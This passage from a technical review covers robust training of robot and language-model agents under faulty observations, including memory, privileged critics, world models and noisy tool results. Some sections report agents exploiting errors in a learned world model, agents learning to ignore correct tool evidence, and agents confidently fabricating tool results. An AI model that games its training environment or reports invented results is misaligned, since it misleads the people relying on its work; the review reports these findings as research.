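A fair test of a schedule trains every policy for the same time and on the same kinds of fault. Many experiments on robust training don't do this. CAP's ablation, for example, removes the faults along with the schedule, and Wu and Vorobeychik combine their schedule with a choice among several runs.

Akkaya and colleagues made the closest comparison for simulated control. They trained one policy with ADR on the block-turning task and four others on fixed ranges taken from different stages of an earlier ADR run. All five started from scratch and trained for the same time. The team tested them in simulation on hand-chosen ranges. The ADR policy reached a high score much sooner than any of the others, and policies trained on wider fixed ranges took longer to learn.

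This supports starting with narrow ranges, but the experiment randomized physics and observation noise together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from scheduling the noise. The test conditions also favoured narrower training. On the logarithmic scale, the breadth of the test ranges was at most −0.348, while the three widest fixed settings ranged from −0.135 to 0.305, so policies trained on those settings spent much of their time on conditions more extreme than those in the test. Still, ADR also learned faster than the policy trained on the narrowest fixed ranges, which had a breadth of −0.881.

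*Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates noise more directly, though outside robotics. Its policy chooses successive measurements for a camera with a single detector. The paper compares constant noise with a linear ramp from zero to the same level, at three noise levels, and reports better performance and more stable training with the ramp. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that scheduling also benefits language-model agents.

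Neither the hand experiment nor the camera experiment separates the effect of the faults' order from the effect of their amount. A linear ramp to σ averages only σ/2, so the policy trains on much milder noise than under constant σ. Training on the ramp's noise levels in random order would control for this difference. If the shuffled version worked just as well, the benefit would come from the milder mixture, and the designer wouldn't need a schedule.

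The result can also depend on when training stops. In the cylinder-assembly experiment described earlier, mild constant noise mostly delayed learning, so a schedule that started clean would probably have looked much better after 400 episodes but made little difference after 2,000. With the strongest noise, success was still low at the end, so increasing the noise gradually could have helped more, but the experiment did not test this.

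## Memory, denoising and learned world models

A corruption schedule determines which faults a policy encounters in training, but the policy can only learn responses that its inputs allow. A policy without memory chooses each action from a single observation. If that observation may be wrong, the policy can respond to it more weakly, but it can't compare it with earlier observations. To do that, it needs to carry a belief about the environment's state from step to step.

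### What memory adds

In the target task, every trial had a new target. Suppose instead that one target moves gradually, with

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + wₜ,

where ρ sets how much of the position carries over to the next step and the random push wₜ keeps the variance at 1. Each reading has noise of variance 1, as before. Without memory, the best answer is still half the reading. An agent with memory can predict the position from its previous estimate and then correct the prediction. For ρ = 0.9, the best correction settles at

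estimate = 0.7 × prediction + 0.3 × reading,

where the prediction is 0.9 times the previous estimate.

| ρ | Loss without memory | Loss with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

When the readings are exact, both agents have zero loss, so clean training gives a policy no reason to use memory here, even if it has one. The difference between the agents is larger when readings are missing. Without memory, the best answer to a missing reading is 0, with a loss of 1. With ρ = 0.9, an agent that remembers an exact reading from the previous step has a loss of only 0.19. If the last reading is ten steps old, the loss rises to 0.88, so memory helps little.

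Designers can give an agent memory in several ways. A transformer can receive a window of recent observations and learn which to attend to. A recurrent network, such as a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, keeps a list of numbers that it updates at every step. A learned world model also keeps such a list, but the list is trained to help predict observations as well as choose actions.

Agents with memory still need to be trained on faults. Every network in Lemmel and colleagues' ensemble had memory, but a small offset in one leg angle still stopped the simulated Ant until the networks resumed learning. Direct tests of memory are also fairly rare. *MEMBOT* (2025) cites a result by Aikins and colleagues in which LSTM policies outperformed both memoryless networks and classical filters when sensors dropped out, but says that few studies have made sensor dropout their main subject.

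### The robot hand without memory

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their block-turning policy as an LSTM. They also trained two policies without memory, one of which kept an LSTM as the value network used in training. They tested all three policies on the physical hand, with ten trials each, and used motion capture to locate the block.

| Memory in the policy | Memory in the value network | Median rotations | Mean |
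|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 13 | 18.8 |
| No | Yes | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| No | No | 3 | 4.6 |

The best trial of either memoryless policy reached 15 rotations, while four LSTM trials reached 27 or more. If every LSTM trial is paired with every trial of the better memoryless policy, as in the earlier noise comparison, the LSTM is ahead in 77.5 of 100 pairs. Equally good policies would produce a gap that wide about 4% of the time. The memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time.

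The team collected the three sets of trials at different times, and repairs to the hand between sessions could have changed its behaviour. The experiment also doesn't isolate how much memory helped with faulty observations, because training randomized the physics too. Some evidence suggests that the policy used memory to handle the physics. After five seconds of simulated handling, the team could tell from the LSTM's internal state, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In a simulator without any randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and reached the same score, so the policy needed memory for the variation rather than for the task itself.

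### Sensors that flicker

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Sensors Fail*. They trained PPO policies on four simulated walking and running robots, both with all sensors working and with sensors that failed and recovered at random. They replaced missing readings with zeros and flagged them as missing. Each sensor could fail on its own, and also belonged to one of three groups that failed together, as sensors on a shared power line would.

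The transformer had the highest median score on all four robots when sensors failed. Most recurrent networks did poorly, and the few that beat the policy with no memory usually did so by a small margin. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute this to how recurrent networks update their memory, which they say suits regular streams of data but makes it hard to retrieve a particular past observation.

The failures that the paper calls persistent are mostly brief. At each step, a group fails with probability 0.55 if it is working and recovers with probability 0.9 if it has failed. On average, about 39% of readings are missing at any moment, but a group's outage lasts only 1.1 steps, and one outage in ten lasts longer than a single step. The missing value is therefore nearly always available one or two observations back, which favours a network that can look up recent observations exactly. The result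 provides little evidence about performance when a sensor stays dead for much longer, such as a minute.

Training time may also have mattered. All the networks trained for a million steps with the same standard PPO settings. On the harder robots, the networks with memory scored lower than the memoryless one even when every sensor worked, so sensor failure does not fully explain their low scores.

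The paper also proves a bound on the expected loss. If sensor i is missing for a share uᵢ of the time and its reading has an average absolute size of hᵢ, the total discounted loss averages at most

L_Q L_π / (1 − γ) × Σ uᵢhᵢ.

L_π limits how sharply the policy's action changes with its observation, and L_Q limits how much a change of action affects future reward. A policy whose action changes less with each sensor reading has a smaller L_π and so a tighter bound. The length of the outages affects only how far the loss can deviate from its average, because the proof assumes a policy that acts on the current observation alone. For a policy with memory, outages of one step and of a hundred steps are very different problems, as the moving target shows.

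### Privileged critics and teachers

Estimating a hidden state from history is harder to learn than reading it directly, but a simulator can help because it has access to the true state. The usual method is a privileged critic, which receives this state during training. PPO trains two networks, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. After an attempt, the algorithm makes the actions taken more likely if the reward was higher than the critic predicted. Only the policy runs on the robot, so the critic can use information that the robot will never have.

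The two-crate task, with labels that are wrong 20% of the time, shows the benefit of a privileged critic. Suppose the robot currently approaches the labelled crate half the time, gaining 1 if the label is right and losing 5 if it is wrong. A critic that receives only the label always predicts −0.1. A privileged critic, which is also told whether the label is right, predicts 0.5 when it is right and −2.5 when it is wrong.

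| Critic | Surplus from approaching, label right | Surplus from approaching, label wrong | Average surplus | Mean square over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the label only | 1.1 | −4.9 | −0.1 | 2.89 |
| Also sees the truth | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.1 | 1.45 |

The surplus is the reward minus the prediction. On average, both critics correctly train the robot to approach less often. But the privileged critic halves the random variation in the training signal, because its prediction separates the effect of a bad label from the effect of the robot's decision. The policy still receives only the label, so it can't come to depend on the extra information.

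In the robot hand, the policy received 22 numbers per step and the critic received 85. The critic's inputs included the joint angles, the block's speed and noise-free versions of the policy's inputs. Andrychowicz and colleagues do not report a version with an ordinary critic, so the size of the benefit from the extra inputs is unknown. *CAP*, the humanoid system described below, includes such a comparison.

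Teacher-student training makes heavier use of the true state. A teacher policy with access to that state first learns through reinforcement learning. A student policy that receives realistic, corrupted observations then learns to copy the teacher's actions. Copying gives the student a target action at every step, whereas a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

The best-known case of training on corrupted observations is the four-legged robot in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki et al., 2022). The robot builds a height map of the ground from its depth sensors. The map is wrong when snow or tall grass looks solid, or when the robot misjudges its own position and the whole map shifts. A teacher policy trained on exact heights, and a student policy learned to copy it using maps with errors that ranged from slight noise, through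 lasting offsets, to noise so strong that the map was useless. The student's recurrent network combined the map with sensor readings from the legs, and a learned gate controlled how much of the map information it used. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from its internal state, so that its memory would hold an estimate of the terrain.

Copying a teacher has a weakness that a privileged critic avoids. In the crate task, a teacher that knows the right crate always walks up to it, and never declines or takes a second look. A student that sees only the label and matches how often the teacher makes each choice will approach the labelled crate 80% of the time and the other one 20%. This earns −0.92 on average, while standing still earns 0. Copying works well when the right response to a fault is to estimate the true state and carry on. When the right response is caution or another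 look, the designer has to let the student learn from reward as well, or restrict what the teacher can see.

### Policies that exploit a learned world model

So far, the true state has come from a hand-written simulator. An agent can also learn its simulator from recordings and practise inside it. This adds a new source of wrong observations, because everything the agent sees during practice is a neural network's prediction.

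In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second, recurrent network to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with 1,088 adjustable values entirely inside these predictions.

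In early runs, the controller found ways to move that kept the imaginary monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. These moves don't work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The model's training recordings came from random play, so a controller that moves with purpose soon reaches situations where the model has had little data and is more likely to be wrong. The controller also received the model's internal numbers as input, which helped it find moves that led the model into these errors.

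Ha and Schmidhuber addressed the problem by making the imaginary game less predictable. Their model outputs a probability distribution over the next frame, and a temperature setting, τ, controls how widely the simulator samples from it.

| Temperature τ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
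| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent taking random actions survives 210 steps in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the model never generated a future in which a monster fires, so the controller got a nearly perfect score without learning anything useful. Higher temperatures made fireballs appear and move erratically, and tricks that relied on one exact prediction stopped working. Too much randomness made the imaginary game too hard to learn from. Similarly, in the Khepera experiments, both too little and too much simulator noise worsened the match with the real robot. A designer has to choose the temperature by testing controllers in the real game, because the worst controllers score highest inside the model.

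Wellmer and Kwok (2021) report in *Dropout's Dream Land* that they couldn't reproduce the temperature results. They instead varied the model itself by applying dropout to the recurrent network, both while it learned to predict and while the controller practised inside it. Dropout removes a new set of units at each step, so the controller practises in a slightly different world every time. This amounts to domain randomization for a simulator that has no friction or mass settings to change.

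They tested it on the Doom scenario and on a car-racing game, again with all practice inside the model.

| Practice inside | Doom | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary world model | 849 | 388 |
| The same model, with mild noise on each predicted frame | Not reported | 442 |
| The same model, with strong noise on each predicted frame | Not reported | 180 |
| A model that used dropout only while it learned | Not reported | −36 |
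| A model with dropout throughout | 933 | 610 |

Random driving scores −53. Mild observation noise helped a little, but changing the model's behaviour helped much more. Training with dropout made the racing model's predictions worse on new data and left the Doom model's about the same, so greater accuracy can't explain the improvement. Wellmer and Kwok conclude that a less accurate model can be better for training if the controller can't rely on any one of its errors. On Doom, their score is still below the 1,092 that Ha and Schmidhuber published.

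### A world model that removes noise

A learned world model can also run alongside the policy as a memory, without replacing the simulator. Many current designs use a recurrent state-space model, which repeats the two steps of the belief update. It predicts the present situation from its memory and the latest actions, then corrects the prediction with the new observation. If the observation fails, the policy can still use the prediction. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), the success rate of a team of agents with such a model fell from 91.4% to 85.2% when one agent's audio was replaced with zeros at a random half of the steps. The rate fell to 30.9% for a version that only joined all the inputs into one list.

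*CAP*, the humanoid system that gives each simulated robot its own fault severity, trains its world model to undo the faults. Its robot, a Unitree G1, has a forward-facing depth camera that delivers 10 images a second, and the simulator corrupts these images in five ways.

| Fault | How the simulator produces it | Range in the middle profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | One offset per episode, plus a new error at every step | Standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.4 for each |
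| Invalid pixels | Scattered pixels lose their reading | 10% to 60% of pixels |
| Blocked patches | Up to six rectangles show the nearest, farthest or a random distance | Sides of 20 to 30 pixels in an image of 64 by 48 |
| Blocked edge | A strip along one border disappears | 15 to 40 images, or 1.5 to 4 seconds, if not the whole episode |
| Whole-image failure | Every pixel shows the same distance for one unbroken stretch | 5% to 40% of the episode |

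The policy chooses leg movements 50 times a second from 93 numbers. Forty-five are direct readings of the body and the current command, such as joint angles, tilt and the previous action. Another 16 come from a small encoder that summarizes the last five body readings and is trained to predict the next one. The encoder receives no camera input, so a covered lens can't affect it. The last 32 come from the world model. Four expert networks turn all 93 numbers into an action, and how much each network contributes depends on the input.

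The world model keeps a memory h of 512 numbers and a random part z. It predicts z from h alone, with a distribution p, and then forms a corrected distribution q that also uses the depth image and body readings. Training minimizes

−log P(clean depth | h, z) − log P(body readings | h, z) + β D(q ‖ p),

where P is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct output and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third term makes the prediction from memory resemble the estimate that uses the camera, which is what allows the memory to carry on through a short failure.

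CAP trains its world model to reconstruct "clean depth", a second image that the simulator renders from the same position, without faults and with the camera held level. An ordinary world model of this kind learns to reconstruct its own input, so it must also reproduce the blocked patches in a corrupted image, and these take up its memory. In the target task, learning to reconstruct the reading y would teach a network to store y, while learning to reconstruct the position x would teach it to store y/2, the best estimate of x.

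According to the paper's equations, the policy receives only a summary of h, and a new depth image does not affect h until the next update. The camera's information is therefore at least a tenth of a second old when the policy uses it. At the test speed, the robot travels 8 centimetres in that time.

CAP never uses the world model to generate practice episodes, so the policy can't learn tricks that work only in its predictions. It can still trust the model too much. With the camera covered, the world model goes on predicting terrain of the kind it met in training, whatever is really underfoot. CAP therefore also corrupts the 32 numbers on their way to the policy, more often at higher severity, in one of three equally likely ways:

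- **Absent.** All 32 numbers become zero.
- **Noisy.** Each number receives Gaussian noise in proportion to its usual spread.
- **Taken from another robot.** The policy receives the world-model output of a different simulated robot, which may be climbing stairs while this one faces a gap.

The last of these is an identity error inside the agent. The numbers are plausible but describe another agent's terrain, and the agent can detect the conflict only from its body readings.

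### What CAP's removal tests left in place

The CAP team tested each policy on 4,096 simulated robots with three random seeds, over steep stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles. The "clean" condition still includes light noise, while the "noisy" one uses the middle profile at severities of 7 to 9, with about half the pixels invalid.

| Policy | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Without corruption of the world model's output | 99.4% | 97.5% |
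| Without the terrain map in the critic | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| Without the body-reading encoder | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| Without the expert networks | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Without the noise curriculum | 99.6% | 89.2% |
| PIE, trained with the same curriculum | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Hiking, trained with the same curriculum | 91.3% | 47.6% |

PIE and Hiking are earlier designs for robots that cross obstacles using a depth camera. PIE reconstructs a height map of the ground, while Hiking passes the depth image through an ordinary image network and reconstructs nothing.

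After training on the same faults, Hiking still failed more than half the time, while CAP failed about once in 50 attempts, so the benefit of this training can depend heavily on the agent's design. It's harder to tell which part of the design is responsible, because Hiking lacks the clean-depth target, the world model's memory and the separate encoder for body readings. None of the removal tests makes the world model reconstruct its corrupted input while keeping everything else the same, so the paper's central idea has no direct test.

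The run without the curriculum kept the world model, the clean-depth target and the critic's terrain map. It still succeeded in 89.2% of noisy attempts, slightly more than PIE did after training on the faults. Adding the curriculum cut failures from 10.8% to 2.1% without worsening results in the clean test. But the paper doesn't report how much noise the run without it trained with, or whether that run still corrupted the world model's output. Those corruptions normally depend on the same severity number as the image faults, so removing the curriculum could have weakened both the corruptions and the faults.

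Corrupting the world model's output made almost no difference in these tests. The only evidence that it helps is one simulated case in which a robot with a covered camera climbs four steps and reaches flat ground. There, the robot took one more unnecessarily high step before walking normally if it was trained with this corruption, and two if it was trained without it.

There is clearer evidence that giving the critic a terrain map helps. Without the map, the success rate on platforms with noisy observations fell from 97.2% to 89.5%, although the policy received the same inputs in both runs.

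On the real robot, the team ran five trials for each combination of terrain and camera condition, with no further training.

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partly covered | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully covered | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With the camera partly covered, the robot had one fewer success in 20 trials. With it fully covered, the robot could still climb stairs by feel, but it failed every time on the other courses. In one further episode, the robot climbed stairs with the camera covered and crossed a gap after the team uncovered it. The team ran no other policy on the real robot, so these trials show that CAP works there, but not that Hiking or PIE would have done worse.

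### Rejecting surprising inputs

CAP must be trained on heavy camera faults to learn what to remove. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, December 2025) instead proposes detecting faults at run time, including kinds that nobody anticipated. It defines surprise as the divergence D(q ‖ p) between the world model's estimate with the new observation, q, and its prediction without it, p. Suppose the model predicts a car 20 metres ahead, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An observation that moves the estimate to 20.5 metres gives a surprise of 0.125, and one that moves it to 26 metres gives 18.

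For an agent with several sensors, the method looks for the combination of inputs with the least surprise and ignores the rest. Seven sensors have 127 possible combinations, so the method ranks the sensors and checks far fewer, with results similar to checking them all. Training also hides sensors at random, because otherwise every missing sensor would itself be surprising.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in driving simulators, with glare, blocked views, noise, unstable brightness and delay on up to five sensors. Their agent generally scored higher than both the same kind of agent with ordinary training and one that used the random masks of Skand and colleagues without choosing among sensors. Under Gaussian noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on that noise. But at least one sensor remained intact in every test, and several of the "sensors" were overhead maps drawn by the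 simulator, showing other vehicles or traffic signals. A real car has no equivalent of these maps, and a single intact one may be enough to drive by.

When the agent has only one sensor, it measures how badly the world model reconstructs each image and rejects any image whose error is more than five standard deviations above normal. It then relies on the model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives, and resets its memory to match that image. In a four-lane driving task, this method scored higher than filtering the images or using them unchanged. Increasing the share of corrupted images generally did more harm than making the corruption stronger. This is consistent with the model's predictions drifting further from the truth the longer the agent goes without a usable image.

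As a related baseline, the CAP team used the world model's reconstruction error to switch between the camera and the body readings, with a threshold that only 2% of clean images exceeded. On the noisy test, this baseline never crossed a platform, gap or hurdle, because it kept rejecting images that still showed the obstacle. The team then trained another version on CAP's camera faults and tested ten thresholds. The highest, 16 times the original, worked best, and at that setting the policy ignored the camera less than 1% of the time. That version succeeded in 86.3% of heavily corrupted attempts, compared with 97.6% for CAP.

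This baseline differs from the method of Zollicoffer and colleagues, whose agent falls back on predictions instead of walking without vision. It still suggests that once a policy has trained on partly corrupted images, discarding them usually hurts performance more than using them. Rejecting images makes more sense for faults that destroy the whole signal or that designers did not think to simulate.

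Surprise is also an imperfect sign of a fault. In the delay tests, every agent's score fell as the lag grew. A delay may still go undetected, because a late image is real and may differ only slightly from what the model predicts. Slow drift or a swapped identity can go undetected for the same reason. Rejecting a correct observation because it is surprising is more dangerous than missing a fault. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, a rule that selects the least surprising combination of sensors may discard the only camera that recorded the child.

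## Language-model agents trained on faulty tool results

Language models can also act as agents that observe text instead of sensor readings. For example, an agent processing a return for a shop reads the customer's messages, calls tools such as an order database, and reads the results. The true state is the contents of the database plus what the customer actually wants. Each message or tool result is an observation, and each reply or tool call is an action.

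| Fault | For a robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | An error in a joint angle | Typing errors, or irrelevant text around the answer |
| Stale data | A position from three steps ago | Yesterday's stock level |
| Missing data | A dead sensor | A timeout, or a list that stops halfway |
| Identity error | Two swapped pedestrians | Another customer's order |

An ambiguous request resembles an observation that fits several true states, because the same words can express different wishes.

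*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten groups of tasks, with a 40% chance of a fault at each tool call and a limit on the number of faults per task. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

### How NoisyAgent works

*Learning to Act under Noise* introduces NoisyAgent, a training method that corrupts both the user and the tools. It works as follows:

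1. Language models build practice environments, each with tools, a database and tasks.
2. Before a task starts, another language model rewrites the simulated user's behaviour. Requests become ambiguous, change along the way or include irrelevant details. The goal stays the same, so the task remains solvable.
3. During the task, the same model alters some tool results. It replaces them with error messages, cuts them short, inserts false information or adds unnecessary details.
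4. The agent attempts each task many times, partly with noise and partly without, and an evaluator model scores each attempt.
5. The training algorithm makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely.
6. When the agent copes with the current noise, the noise increases.

The list of tool faults has no separate entry for out-of-date results.

Step 5 uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value network. It scores an attempt with reward r as (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts at the same task. NoisyAgent puts clean and noisy attempts in separate groups. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy attempts does.

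| Attempt | Score in one joint group | Score in separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, succeeds | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean, fails | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy, succeeds | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy, fails | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Scoring noisy and clean attempts in separate groups gives the most weight to successes despite noise and failures without it. This removes much of the fault's own effect from the training signal, as a privileged critic does. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a few noisy attempts together with a majority of clean ones.

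For step 6, NoisyAgent measures the gap between the success rates of clean and noisy attempts. Training starts without noise. Whenever the gap for a type of noise falls below 0.05, the method raises the share of noisy attempts, up to half, and makes the noise harder through more frequent tool faults or more difficult users.

Under this rule, a failing agent can look robust, because the score of an agent that fails nearly every task can't drop much further. In the paper's tests, an untrained model completed 1.75% of travel bookings without noise and 0.75% with it. That one-point gap is well below the threshold, and the same model's gap was below five points on four of the six groups of tasks. CAP's rule for humanoid robots avoids this problem because it uses the success rate itself.

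### Results and removal tests

The researchers trained the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. They tested the trained models on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, and on VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. The noisy versions of both benchmarks come from AgentNoiseBench, which several of the same researchers built. The table gives the average success rate across the six groups of tasks. In the table, "clean training" refers to GSPO, the variant of GRPO on which NoisyAgent is based.

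| Model | Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| 8B | Clean | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| 8B | NoisyAgent | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| 32B | None | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| 32B | Clean | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| 32B | NoisyAgent | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Training with noise raises scores by 4 to 5 points over clean training on the noisy test and by 1 to 2 points on the clean test. Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

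The removal tests cover only food delivery and the smaller model.

| Version | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyAgent | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Fixed noise difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

An agent trained with noise in every attempt learned almost nothing and did worse on the noisy test than an agent trained without noise. NoisyAgent beat clean training by 5.5 points on that test. Mixing clean and noisy attempts at a fixed difficulty gave 4 of those points, and the schedule added the other 1.5, or six more successes in 400 attempts. The evidence for mixing is therefore much stronger than for scheduling. None of the tests compared separate groups with a joint one.

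Constant exposure to faults doesn't always prevent learning. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to choose the right tool for a request. When they corrupted every training example with typos, misleading tool descriptions or decoy tools, the model scored 64.3% on clean requests, compared with 63.8% after clean training. Their tasks need only one correct call, whereas NoisyAgent's take many steps, which gives faults more chances to ruin an attempt.

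### The claim that noise improves clean performance

*Learning to Act under Noise* reports that NoisyAgent also beats clean training on clean tests, whereas robust training of other kinds of agent usually somewhat reduces performance on such tests. NoisyAgent scores higher in all twelve comparisons (six groups of tasks and two model sizes), but the gains are small, from 0.5 to 3 points. On food delivery, the smaller model's gain of 1 point amounts to four more successes in 400 attempts.

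Each result in the paper is an average over four tests of the same trained model. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the twelve comparisons involve only two pairs of trained models, and a lucky training run could raise a model's score on all six groups at once.

More training data is an unlikely explanation, because noisy attempts replace clean ones instead of adding to them. Difficulty is more plausible, and the paper suggests that noise acts as "implicit difficulty augmentation". The algorithm discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, so the agent learns nothing more from a clean task once it always succeeds. Noise makes some attempts fail, which lets the agent learn from the task again. Harder clean tasks might have the same effect. *SENTINEL* (2026), for instance, generates new training tasks from an agent's own failures. *NoisyAgent* does not compare noisy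 training with training on harder clean tasks.

NoisyAgent's output was also longer, averaging 3,923 tokens (word fragments) on clean shop tasks, compared with 1,982 after clean training. Longer replies may prevent misunderstandings with the simulated user, regardless of why the agent writes them.

The paper's appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench as training data and describes no separate set of test tasks. The same is true for the models trained on clean data, so this doesn't directly favour NoisyAgent, but the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

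Other work gives the claim little support. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from Meituan, where several of NoisyAgent's researchers work, describes a similar noise curriculum and calls the clean results "comparable or even slightly better". *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained agents with tools that randomly reported being unavailable. Low error rates barely changed the final success rate, and a rate of 10% slowed learning and made it less stable. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the difference in clean scores was far smaller than the margin of error. These results suggest that moderate noise need not harm clean performance, but not that it reliably improves it.

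### Retry, switch or stop

An agent with tools can often check a doubtful result by repeating the call, using another tool or asking the user what they meant, whereas a robot usually has to wait for its sensor's next reading. When a result is old, the agent has to choose between answering from it and fetching a new one. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) points out that the right choice depends on the subject as well as the time elapsed, since a stock price is out of date within minutes but a list of United Nations members may stay accurate for a year.

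Training on faults can make agents more persistent. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on six runtime errors, such as timeouts, that had not occurred in training. The errors lowered the clean-trained model's score by 31.5 points and the fault-trained model's by 23.1. The fault-trained model failed 702 attempts, compared with 808 for the clean-trained model. It gave up without another call in about 240 of these, down from 380, but made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428.

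In this test only the first call fails, and a correct second call earns full marks, so retrying is always the right choice. In real use, a tool may be down all day. Chen and colleagues therefore decide in advance what the agent must do in each training episode. In some episodes, a retry can work. In others, the simulator blocks one tool throughout, and the agent has to find an alternative. In the rest, it blocks every route, and the agent should hand the case to a person. They also add random faults. Six kinds are visible, such as timeouts and rejected passwords, and three are silent: partial, stale and false data.

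During training, the agent's prompt also included recovery notes, which listed alternative tools, gave rules for when to retry or stop, and recorded how often the agent had recovered from each error. The researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 402 new tasks, with and without the notes.

| Agent | No faults | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
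| Trained, without notes | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Notes alone helped much more than training alone, but they were updated after each test task with the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded, which is feedback a deployed agent may not get. Their effect also depended on the fault. After timeouts, notes raised the untrained agent's success rate from 12.4% to 32.5%. With false data, they lowered it from 33.8% to 29.2%, but the trained agent with notes reached 39.8%. With stale data, notes raised the untrained agent's rate from 28.9% to 31.6%, and the trained agent with notes reached 37.0%. Each model had only one training run.

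The reward gives no credit for stopping correctly, so the experiment can't show that the agent learned when to give up. The simulator also makes retries safer than they are in practice, because it never carries out a call when it reports a visible error. A real payment service can complete a refund and then time out, so an agent that has learned to retry might refund the customer twice.

Dong and colleagues turn user corrections into training data. They find the first mistake in a failed attempt, return the environment to that point and have a simulated user object to the mistake. They keep the continuation as a training example only if the agent then completes the task. Their tool faults come from 24,510 error messages that the team recorded while running agents on nine benchmarks, so they are more realistic than invented ones.

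### Believing false results and doubting correct ones

A false result is harder to handle than an error message because nothing marks it as wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote web search results to support a plausible but wrong answer. The 14 models they tested adopted that answer 68.0% of the time on average. The team then tried to train three models to resist, using questions with both correct and corrupted results.

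| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Imitating successful attempts, including resistance | 78.6% | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Preferring resistance over adoption | 78.4% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, with reward for correct answers | 80.6% | 71.3% | 68.1% |

The figures show how often each model adopted the false answer. No method lowered this rate by more than 4.7 percentage points, and GRPO raised it for two of the three models. Imitation also cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy when the search results were correct, from 94.5% to 85.6%.

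The task was difficult partly because every search for a given question supported the same false answer, so searching again added no information. But even when the models could answer a question correctly without searching, they adopted the false answer 56.4% of the time.

A model can notice a tool's error and still give the wrong answer. In a test with a corrupted calculator, one Qwen model mentioned a conflict while reasoning in 96.0% of the cases where it went on to answer wrongly, and it mentioned the correct value in 64.2% of those cases.

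The opposite failure is distrust of correct results, which agents can learn when training rewards them for ignoring the tool. *SOAR* (2026) replaced correct search evidence with misleading text in part of the training data. The agents could answer the affected questions from memory, so they earned more reward when they disregarded the search. Agents trained with Search-R1, an earlier method, came to rely too much on memory, and their rate of fabricated evidence rose by 2.15%. With the paper's own method, which tracks where each piece of information came from, the rate rose by 0.33%. The robot arms that largely stopped using depth images with holes had adapted similarly.

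Instructions alone can make agents distrust tool results. When Yang and colleagues told agents to compare search results with what they already knew, adoption of false answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy when the results were correct also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy unchanged.

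An agent that distrusts a result may also invent its own. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents confidently reported made-up results in 6 to 26% of runs with tool faults. A reward for convincing replies would encourage fabrication, so here too the reward should depend on the true state.

### Faults without a unit of severity

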